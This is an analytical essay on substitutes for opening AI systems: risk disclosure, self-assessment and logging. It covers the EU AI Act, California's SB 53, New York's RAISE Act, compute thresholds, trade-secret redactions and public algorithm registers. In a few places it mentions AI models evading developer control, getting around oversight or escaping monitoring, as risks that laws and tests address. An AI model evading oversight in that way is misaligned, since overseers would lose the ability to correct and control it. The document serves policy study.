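# Risk disclosure, self-assessment and logging as substitutes for opening AI systems

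## Why regulators look for substitutes for opening the algorithm

Algorithmic transparency is the principle that people outside an organisation should be able to find out how its automated systems reach their results. Legal scholars had been calling for it for about twenty years when *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the idea. Electronic voting strengthened the demand in the United States, according to Shen Weiwei (沈伟伟, 2019) in *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The Myth of the Algorithmic Transparency Principle"). After the disputed presidential election of 2000, Congress promoted electronic voting machines through the Help America Vote Act of 2002. Many manufacturers entered the market, and voters then found that they could not check whether a machine had recorded their vote correctly. Publishing the code seemed to be the solution. The same demand arose again as public bodies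 and companies began to use software to approve loans, award welfare and select taxpayers for audit.

Direct openness means giving outsiders access to a system's code, weights, training data or internal logic. (Weights are the numbers that a machine-learning system adjusts during training and that then determine its output for a given input.) Lawmakers have seldom required this, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* describes a shift in transparency efforts away from disclosing source code and data. Much of the law now relies on indirect transparency measures, which are duties that produce information about a system's risks, management or behaviour without opening the system itself. The three most important here require organisations to publish the risks of their systems, to assess and reduce those risks themselves, and to keep automatic logs of what the systems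 do.

Suppose a public office that pays housing benefit buys an AI system to decide applications. The supplier trained it on several years of the office's past decisions. A clerk enters the applicant's income, rent and household size, and the system approves or refuses the application. The supplier will not show how the system works, and the contract does not require it to. A refused applicant wants to know whether the decision was right. The office has to answer for the refusal but knows little more about it than the applicant does.

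Opening this system could mean disclosing the source code of the program that trains and runs the model, the model's weights, the old applications it learned from, or a working copy on which others can try out invented cases. The supplier could give these to everyone, or only to a regulator or an expert bound to secrecy. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019) notes that the public, regulators, forensic analysts and researchers often need different levels of detail. Much of the disagreement over openness comes from people having different kinds of access in mind.

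### Four objections to direct openness

The supplier will most likely answer that the system is a trade secret. Under EU Directive 2016/943, information is a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. *Legal Means of Providing the Principle of Transparency of the Artificial Intelligence* (Kharitonova, 2023) argues that a duty to publish code or architecture would end both the secrecy and the legal protection that depends on it. It adds that firms have few other protections, since EU copyright law doesn't cover algorithms and patents for AI systems are hard to get. In the United States, the obstacle is partly the cost to the state. *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* (Yoo, 2024) cites *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court ruling under which a government that passes on a firm's trade secrets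 owes compensation, and suggests that the state might have to pay each time it turned over an algorithm under subpoena. But these rules determine who bears a loss, and legislators can change them. Kharitonova says that firms that give up secrecy should get stronger protection against third parties, as patent law already provides. The housing office could also have made inspection a condition of the purchase.

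The objection that people will game a published algorithm has the best-known example. Google once published the criteria of PageRank, its method for ranking web pages. According to Shen, content farms and phishing sites used them to raise their rankings, and Google gradually stopped disclosing the method. Kroll and colleagues have the same worry about tax audits and airport screening, where anyone who knows the selection rule can try to avoid being selected. How much this objection should count depends on whether people can change the system's inputs without changing the facts that matter. Voters cannot, which is why Shen accepts that publishing a voting machine's code would do little harm. Housing benefit looks closer to voting than to web search, because the conditions of entitlement are public law anyway and an applicant who meets them is not cheating. If the office also used the system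 to choose which applications to check for fraud, secrecy would be easier to defend for that part.

Privacy matters more in the housing case because the training data are other people's incomes, debts and family circumstances. Releasing the model without the data may not be enough to protect them. The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that an outsider may be able to infer the data from the model. Explaining a single decision can raise the same problem, since a lender who shows exactly how a rule produced a result has to show the financial details that went into it. Kroll and colleagues add that a person who studies their own decision closely can often draw conclusions about other people's. Redaction or private inspection would address some of these concerns, but full publication would not.

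The last objection is that readers would learn little even if the supplier gave them everything. Most people cannot read source code, and Kroll and colleagues argue that inspecting it gives even experts only a very limited ability to predict what a program will do. The stock example is Heartbleed, a security flaw introduced in 2011 into OpenSSL, public code on which hundreds of thousands of web servers relied. Thousands of computer scientists worked with that code regularly, but, as Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* notes, nobody identified the flaw until 2014. Shen also cites a theoretical limit, Rice's theorem, which establishes that no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, especially those designed with proof in mind. AI tools have also made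 code much easier to read since these works were published.

Machine learning adds a problem that better reading of code does not solve. The housing system's code would show the learning method, which may be a standard one, but the rule for refusing applicants was learned from old decisions and is stored in the weights. An expert with the weights could reproduce any refusal from the same inputs and still be unable to explain it in ordinary terms. Yoo allows that disclosing variables and weights would at least reveal open reliance on race, gender or religion. It would not reveal proxies, which are harmless-looking variables that stand in for forbidden ones, as a postcode may stand in for ethnicity. Disclosure can also wrongly suggest discrimination, since a developer may include a forbidden variable to correct a bias in the training data. The weights also would not show whether the model is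 still accurate. If rents have doubled since the office made the decisions in the training set, a model that once predicted well may now refuse the wrong people.

Disclosure may also fail to show which system was actually running. Many suppliers retrain their models, so a disclosed version may be out of date by the time anyone reads it. A program's behaviour can also depend on the other software on the machine, the hardware and the time of day. Kroll and colleagues write that however open a rule is, people can still wonder whether the office used it in their own case or whether an official singled them out arbitrarily.

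### What the objections do and do not establish

Kharitonova concludes that full disclosure of source code or model architecture is neither possible nor justified. She considers it impossible because no disclosure could be comprehensive, given its cost and the rights it would infringe, and because disclosing a black-box model's algorithm would have no legal meaning if no human could follow it. She does not estimate the cost. She proposes compulsory audit and certification of AI models, a right to refuse automated processing and a right to object to its results. She also supports a stronger duty on developers and suppliers to keep assessing the likely harm to human rights and to take steps against it, which is close to self-assessment as EU law now frames it.

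Kroll and colleagues argue more exactly that source code is "neither necessary" nor "sufficient" to show that a process is fair. It is insufficient for the reasons just given. It is unnecessary because designers can build a system that proves chosen facts about its decisions while keeping its workings hidden, for instance by cryptographic methods. They care most about proving procedural regularity, meaning that the decision-maker announced a set of rules in advance and applied the same rules in every case. A housing system could pass that test while consistently applying a bad rule, as they acknowledge. They also insist that accountability has to be part of the design from the start, because the tools available while engineers are building a system are much stronger than anything they can add later, which is a problem for an office that has already bought one.

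Three of the four objections apply mainly to publication and are much weaker against confidential inspection by a regulator or a court's expert. Yoo notes that Frank Pasquale, the legal scholar who made "black box" the common name for such systems, argues for a "qualified transparency" that respects intellectual property. The fourth objection, that code alone reveals little, applies no matter who reads the code. It could justify asking for less, or asking for the training data, test results and a running copy as well, as advocates of direct access do. Yoo partly takes the second approach, calling for disclosures about training data and pre-release testing, followed by continued evaluation after release. In a later article written alone, Kroll (2018) argues that policy should aim to disclose the assumptions and choices behind a system, and why its makers judged it adequate, instead of explaining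 each thing it does.

Substitutes for opening the algorithm share some of the weaknesses of disclosing code. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll and colleagues warn that without the source code, the input data and the full operating environment, there is no guarantee that even a log of what a program did reflects what the system really did. Disclosed records are therefore open to the same doubt as disclosed code. Shen describes the practice of burying important facts under irrelevant ones, so that each further page of disclosure makes the system harder to understand. A supplier can do this with a risk report as easily as with code.

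### Three indirect measures

The indirect measures differ in when they act and in whose hands the information ends up.

| Measure | When it acts | Who produces the information | Who receives it | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk disclosure | Before use, with later updates | The supplier or the office | Buyers, applicants, the general public | A public statement that the system more often errs on irregular incomes, and what the supplier did about it |
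| Self-assessment and mitigation | Before use, and again during use | The supplier and the office, each for its own part | Mainly the organisation itself; a regulator where the law provides for it | A test of refusal rates across groups, followed by a rule that a clerk rechecks certain refusals |
| Logging | The system writes the log during use; people read it after harm | The system, with the supplier deciding what it records | The office, a regulator, or a court | A dated entry with the inputs, the model version and the result for each application |

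Risk disclosure, self-assessment and logging differ from explaining a single decision, which means telling one person why they got a particular result. The European Parliamentary Research Service treats understanding a whole system and understanding one outcome as separate tasks that may need different techniques. European data protection law entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A log entry may help someone write an explanation, but by itself it records only that, for example, the system refused application 4,117 at a given minute on given inputs, without giving the reason.

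Outside audits also differ in that the auditor is independent of the supplier and the office and examines the system first-hand, often with some direct access. With the indirect measures, the organisation that would suffer from bad news also records it, or at least decides what the machine will record. Hood (2007), in *What happens when transparency meets blame-avoidance?*, finds that when public officials want to avoid blame, transparency duties can have no effect, side-effects, or the opposite of their intended effect. He was writing about government in general, but a supplier drafting its own risk statement has the same incentive.

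Scholars of public administration also commonly credit Hood with the distinction between direct and indirect transparency. Transparency is usually called direct when the public can observe an activity or its results, and indirect when only experts or other intermediaries can verify them. This distinction is based on who can look, but for AI systems it is more useful to ask what they can examine. A risk statement on the office's website counts as direct transparency under the usual definition because anyone can read it, yet it leaves the system as closed as before. A regulator's engineer who runs the model in a locked room has direct access to it, although the public sees nothing.

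### The EU AI Act

All three measures appear in the EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act works much like product-safety law. It bans a few uses outright and, among permitted uses, sets the strictest duties for high-risk systems. Those duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system or places it on the market, and on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. A system can be high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, education and access to public benefits, while Annex I lists laws on products such as toys and medical devices, in which AI may serve as a safety component. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them. It entered into force six days before that date (White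 & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The new dates, published in the EU's Official Journal, are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The regulation's stated reasons are that technical standards and guidance were late, member states were slow to set up national authorities, and keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs too far.

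In the housing example, the supplier is the provider and the office is the deployer. The system falls under Annex III because it judges eligibility for public assistance. The high-risk duties may still not bind them until after December 2027. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption depends on when the provider lawfully placed the first unit of that type and model on the market. An office that buys its copy in 2029 can therefore benefit from the grace period if another customer bought the same unchanged model in time.

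## Published risk reports from developers of the most capable models

Risk disclosure has moved faster for frontier models than for high-risk systems such as the housing office's. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. California has required their developers to publish safety documents since January 2026. This requirement is based on an older theory about how people use published information.

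### From publication to safer behaviour

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared 18 transparency policies in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, and described how effective disclosure starts an action cycle, in which readers change their behavior because of the information and the company that published it then changes its own. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, draws on that work and stresses that the company's response must also serve the policy's original goal. This failed to happen after US law made food producers declare sesame as an allergen. More products began to list sesame, because declaring it too often was less risky for producers than leaving it out, and people with the allergy had fewer foods to choose from.

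Readers of a report on a frontier model might include a hospital choosing between two chatbots, an investor, a journalist or a legislator. Each needs something different from the report and can fail to act for a different reason. The hospital cannot switch if every model that is good enough has the same weakness. The journalist may lack the expertise to notice that a company left out an important test, although academics who score developers on transparency indices can help.

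### Whether silence gives the worst supplier away

If readers punish bad news, a company may prefer to publish nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument in 1981 that silence would not protect such a company, even if no law required disclosure.

Suppose three suppliers each offer the housing office an AI system, and the systems decide 1%, 4% and 7% of applications wrongly. The office knows these rates but not which supplier has which, and it will pay €10,000 less for every percentage point of error it expects. If no supplier publishes its rate, the office expects the average, 4%, from each. The 1% supplier can then raise its price by €30,000 by publishing its rate, so it does. The office now knows that each remaining supplier has a rate of either 4% or 7%, so it expects 5.5% from each. The 4% supplier can now raise its price by €15,000 by publishing,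 so it publishes too. The office can then infer that the last supplier's rate is 7%, even if that supplier publishes nothing.

The argument fails if the suppliers can lie without being caught. All three will then claim 1%, including the 7% supplier, and the office will go back to expecting 4% from each. A housing office could at least test a system on old cases. Claims about frontier models are harder to check, because results vary with the test set-up and outsiders often lack the version that the developer tested. Anthropic and OpenAI both published a standard measure of their models' training in late 2026, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that they had measured it on different datasets. Claims about the risk of a catastrophe are even harder to check, because there is no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

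The office also has to interpret a supplier's silence correctly. If it assumes that a silent supplier is average, the 7% supplier keeps €30,000 that it would lose by publishing. Shen and colleagues doubt that most readers can handle even the information they do get. Federal home loans in the United States come with 50 disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and do not curb predatory lending.

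Publishing can also cost more than it earns. Suppose each supplier loses €20,000 by publishing, because rivals learn from its report. The 1% supplier still publishes. The 4% supplier would lose €20,000 to gain €15,000, so it does not publish, and the office can no longer tell it from the 7% supplier. Frontier developers also worry about what rivals could learn. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a review by an outside testing organisation, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

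A supplier must also know its own error rate before readers can infer anything from its silence. When a developer publishes no result for a test, readers cannot tell whether it never ran the test or ran it and disliked the result. A law can address some of these failures by requiring companies to run the tests and punishing false reports.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, the year before and then convened a working group to draft a policy framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In the text of the Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but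 found that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. This finding bears on the economists' argument because market pressure had produced some disclosure, but not enough.

The Act defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward). Anyone who has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the important duties fall on large developers.

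A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover wrongful refusals of housing benefit, however many people they affect.

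The framework has to describe how the developer

- sets the thresholds at which it treats a capability as dangerous, and tests models against them
- chooses mitigations, and reviews whether they suffice before it releases a model or uses it widely in-house
- uses outside assessors and recognised standards
- protects unreleased weights from theft
- responds to serious incidents and makes sure that staff follow the framework
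- handles the risks of its own internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. But it chooses the framework's contents itself. The Act requires it to explain how it sets its thresholds but does not prescribe them. Because a developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to prefer modest promises.

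Developers must publish a separate report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, no later than its release. Smaller frontier developers need to give only basic product information: a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under the framework. They can include this in a system card, the long technical document that developers often publish with a model. The Act requires only a summary, not the test questions or raw results that another researcher would need to repeat the work.

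The public sees less of what happens before release. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Legislators amended the bill to remove these assessments from the part that requires publication. Developers also report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. California's public records law doesn't cover any of these submissions.

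A developer may redact the published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, cut from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes nothing breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

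GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on the Act's first year that the Carnegie Endowment also published, describes the design as trusting companies to choose their safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The statute is much more detailed about the companies' role than the government's. It protects employees who report dangers or violations to the Attorney General, but it creates no inspectorate and gives no agency a routine right to repeat a developer's tests.

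### New York and the European Union

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, lists New York and Illinois as the other US states with laws like California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. It too requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The amended Act set 1 January 2027 as its start date, so New York has not yet been able to enforce it.

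The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act duties it covers are binding, and a company that does not sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Signatories send a safety framework and a report on each such model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. They have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive parts.

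| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reader | The public, subject to redactions | The public, subject to redactions | The AI Office, with summaries for the public where necessary |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breach of the AI Act |
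| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Commission able to impose fines since August 2026 |

The European rules may make less information public than California's, but they allow the AI Office to demand more information from companies and to fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million. Little is publicly known about enforcement under either regime. The Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, and California's first official summary of safety incidents, which will be anonymised, is due from January 2027.

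### Which models the compute threshold catches

These laws use the amount of computation in training to identify the models that matter, but this can be a poor guide. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). His figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training, according to a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). This matters because California's count also includes reinforcement learning.

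Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, notes that the statement is consistent with the company's largest models having used more compute. But SB 53 requires risk reports only for frontier models, and the framework has to cover only those models. Anthropic could therefore have released most of its 2026 models without any of the documents described above. It publishes system cards anyway, as it did before the Act, but a developer that cared less about its reputation for safety could publish only what the law requires.

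Outsiders also could not have noticed this, because laboratories usually keep such figures secret. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic: Most of This Year's Claude Models Used Under 10²⁶ FLOPs of Training Compute") reports that, according to McCandlish, outsiders had generally overestimated the computation used to train Claude. Anyone relying on public estimates would have thought that the Act covered models that it did not. He added that reliance on this threshold had already left one incident, involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face, outside the rules.

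The threshold is a poor fit because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Nesov guesses that methods that became available in 2026 cut the computation needed to about a third. A model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations would then need 10^26, and the Act would no longer cover it, because it applies only above that number. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026, and McCandlish expects the change to affect his own company more than most. If efficiency tripled every year, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of gains.

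Replacing computation with another single measure may not help much. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories set common limits using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan objects that this leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Anthropic would rather use a combination of tests, covering what finished models can do, how well they can escape monitoring and how much they contribute to AI research, along with independent evaluators inside the laboratories.

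One advantage of computation over capability tests is that a developer can estimate it before training starts and so know whether the law will apply. SB 53 makes this a criterion for the yearly review of its definitions. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes the review, and the first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The Department must also consider how simple a definition is and whether outsiders can verify that it applies. The present threshold is simple but, on Anthropic's evidence, hard for outsiders to verify. A lower threshold combined with a capability test after training would cover more of the models the law should cover, but would leave developers near the threshold with some uncertainty about whether the law applies to them.

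### When other laws punish a false claim

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a material falsehood or omitted something needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Damages depend on the investors' losses, so they can far exceed $1 million.

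Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company warned investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November 2026, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, it had said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the direction of the company's research. But someone who read only the system card would not have learned that the company had met the threshold, which is the more important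 fact.

Securities law protects investors, and a risk counts as material if it matters to a reasonable investor. A danger that falls mostly on other people may have little effect on the share price until lawsuits or new regulation seem likely. The law's disclosure duties also apply only to companies that raise money from the public, and a filing about the whole business does not have to describe each model's tests.

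The Federal Trade Commission has long had the power to act on behalf of customers against unfair or deceptive business practices, and this covers promises that no law required a company to make. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency confirmed in October it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena does not establish wrongdoing, but it lets the agency compare what a company published with what its staff wrote to each other. That would help with the first weakness in the economists' argument, the problem of claims that readers cannot check.

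Competitors can sometimes check claims too. Under the Lanham Act, a US company can sue a rival whose misleading claims harm it. Shen and colleagues give the example of POM Wonderful, a juice maker that sued Coca-Cola over the labelling of a pomegranate drink, although a jury eventually found for Coca-Cola. AI companies can recognise a suspicious test result better than any agency, but they may be slow to sue because they have their own claims to defend.

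These rules all punish false claims but do little about vague ones. A company that promises "industry-leading safeguards" is much harder to prove wrong than one that publishes a failure rate. Liability therefore works better when companies must also publish specific facts, such as the results of a named test.

### Redactions and trade secrets

SB 53 lets a developer omit specific facts that are trade secrets, and almost anything inside an AI company might be one. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, pointed this out two weeks before the Act became law, when California, New York, Michigan and Illinois were all considering similar bills. Knowledge of which methods fail can be a trade secret, as can the fact that a company is pursuing a certain capability. Hattingh imagines a developer with a new, very efficient safety test that any rival could copy once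 it knew the basic idea. The developer could legally redact the whole test, and readers couldn't judge the test's result.

Companies may also claim secrecy for facts that a court would find do not qualify, and courts usually decide this only when someone sues. Hattingh observed that the drafts in the other three states let the attorney general request the unredacted text, but California's did not. SB 53 as enacted still has no procedure for requesting the text or contesting a redaction.

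Hattingh's main proposal is that a company should not be able to use trade secrecy to redact information the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. Companies could still redact information on other grounds, such as public safety. The attorney general could also review redactions and, after hearing from the company, require a fuller version. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals provide precedents, since they let the government challenge a claim of secrecy and let members of the public petition for a challenge.

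Under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a company's claim to compensation depends on what it could reasonably expect when it submitted its data. The Supreme Court protected data that Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency under a legal guarantee of secrecy, but not data it submitted after that guarantee ended. In 2002, a federal appeals court went further and struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products, because the industry had come to expect secrecy even without a guarantee. Hattingh fears that generous exemptions now will create the same expectation among AI companies and make stricter laws more expensive later.

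Defenders of SB 53 can reply that it permits only "necessary" redactions. A document with unnecessary ones arguably fails to comply, which exposes a large developer to a penalty, and the five-year retention rule preserves the evidence. The Attorney General could probably obtain the full text in a lawsuit, and an employee who knew that a redaction hid a bad result could report it. Defenders can also argue that a company has less reason to invent a better safety test if it must give the test to competitors. This reply partly answers the concern about dishonest redactions, but it doesn't resolve Hattingh's example of the efficient safety test, where the secret is genuine and the public still needs it. A regulator who reads the full text in confidence, as in the EU, could judge the test without giving it to rivals.

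### Three ways a disclosure duty can miss its goal

Shen and colleagues identify three fallacies in disclosure policy, and trade secrets are only part of their concern. They write about training data, mainly under the EU AI Act and California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the datasets they used. Most of their reasoning also applies to risk reports.

The first fallacy, called a specification gap, occurs when the law requires something other than what its goal demands. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their data include personal information, but this tells readers almost nothing about whether a developer used theirs. To find out, they would need to be able to submit a name or document and receive a yes or no, which no current law provides for. Checking whether data represent the population fairly takes a large random sample or the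 full dataset. SB 53 has a similar gap, because readers can learn from a summary of test results that a developer considers its model safe, but can seldom judge whether the developer is right.

A published summary of training data can start an inquiry but can't finish it. A publisher who sees a certain source listed has grounds to ask further questions, and Shen and colleagues mention a US court that allowed data owners to inspect a developer's training data. This works for people with money and a legal claim, but it is less useful to someone worried about a catastrophe that has not happened, because they have no injury to sue over.

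Disclosure laws are poorly enforced when nobody checks the disclosures. Shen and colleagues find a discouraging record in American nutrition labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model. In random samples from 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 looks even weaker, because it names no enforcement agency and penalties under the most likely route to enforcement are at most $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books may invite a lawsuit that costs far more, so breaking the disclosure law can be rational.

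SB 53 answers part of this with a named enforcer, a penalty 400 times larger and an express ban on false statements. Its protection of whistleblowers may matter most, because the employees who ran a test know whether the published summary is honest. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The protection covers only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from it. The Act also does not give the Attorney General the experts needed to recognise a misleading evaluation. The FDA had many scientists and still could not keep up with food labels, but it had hundreds of thousands of claims to check, while California has only a handful of large developers.

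Even accurate disclosures may change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Readers may not understand the disclosures or may have no better product to choose. Most developers train on as much of the internet as they can, so a customer who objects has few alternatives. Companies can also technically meet a disclosure requirement with vague descriptions such as "publicly available online content".

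Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can interpret them for everyone else. A single competent reader may be enough to expose a bad report. Legislators can also act on the reports. GovAI presents SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence for later laws, at a time when acting too early and acting too late both carry risks. On that view, the Act could succeed even if no customer ever changed supplier because of a risk report. In November 2026, fourteen months after enacting SB 53, California announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It is hard to tell from outside how much the companies' own reports contributed to that decision.

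## Public registers and notices for systems that decide about people

California's rules cover a handful of very capable models. The applicant whom the housing office refused may not even have been told that an AI system was involved. A public register could at least fix that. It is an online database with a short entry for each automated system it covers, usually those that public bodies use. Amsterdam and Helsinki became the first cities to publish one in September 2020. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites a survey that found 69 active registers and similar repositories worldwide by 2024. Britain made entries compulsory for its central government departments that year.

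The office that uses a system normally writes the register entry itself. Most entries give the system's name, its purpose and the body responsible for it. The Dutch national standard groups its fields under general information, responsible use, functioning and metadata. It has a single free-text field for data, which does not separate training data from the data the system processes in daily use. Nine European cities jointly developed a standard that has a separate field for training data and an optional question about bias in the data.

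Few registers require an independent check of their entries. New York City publishes a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use. State auditors noted in August 2026 that the city relies on those agencies to report their own tools, according to the news outlet City & State (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest list documented a record number of tools, but a longer list could still omit the tools that matter most.

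Choosing what to register is partly a political decision. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen studied the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers in 2022 and found mostly uncontroversial municipal uses, with no welfare-fraud detection or predictive policing. A register's definition of AI can also exclude systems. Peljto and colleagues point out that European Commission guidelines give logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating probabilities, as an example of something that is not AI. If the housing office scored applicants that way, a register using the EU definition might not list the system, even though a wrong refusal would harm an applicant just as much.

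The best evidence on whether registers work comes from the Netherlands, where Esther Nieuwenhuizen found in 2024 that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing. Only 5% of entries included an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, and watchdogs said the information was of limited use to them. But she found that filling in the form made civil servants ask whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was. She called it a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". This benefit comes from having to write the entry, even if nobody reads it.

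### China's algorithm filing

China's register covers private platforms, and the public can see only part of it. A regulation on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products a user sees, took effect in March 2022. Providers must file algorithms that could shape public opinion or mobilise people with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The newsletter Pekingnology, in *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, went through the user manual that the regulator published that February. The provider

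1. identifies itself, with its registration number, address, business licence and number of monthly active users
2. describes the product, including who uses it, whether users must register under their real names and whether the government had approved it beforehand
3. names each function of the product and describes it in fewer than 500 Chinese characters
4. gives the algorithm's type, name, version, launch date and field of use, and uploads a security self-assessment and the text it plans to publish
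5. describes the algorithm in up to 200 characters, picks its use from a menu, and states whether the inputs include biometric or identity data
6. lists the open-source and in-house datasets that it used for training, with a short description of each
7. completes pages on the algorithm's strategy and on its risks and how to prevent them, neither of which appears in the manual.

Accounts differ on whether companies must list their training datasets when they register an algorithm in China. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (Sheehan and Du, 2022), describes the list as a requirement. Pekingnology reads the same form as letting a company leave that part blank. If Pekingnology is right, the regulator may know no more than the public about the data many of these systems were trained on.

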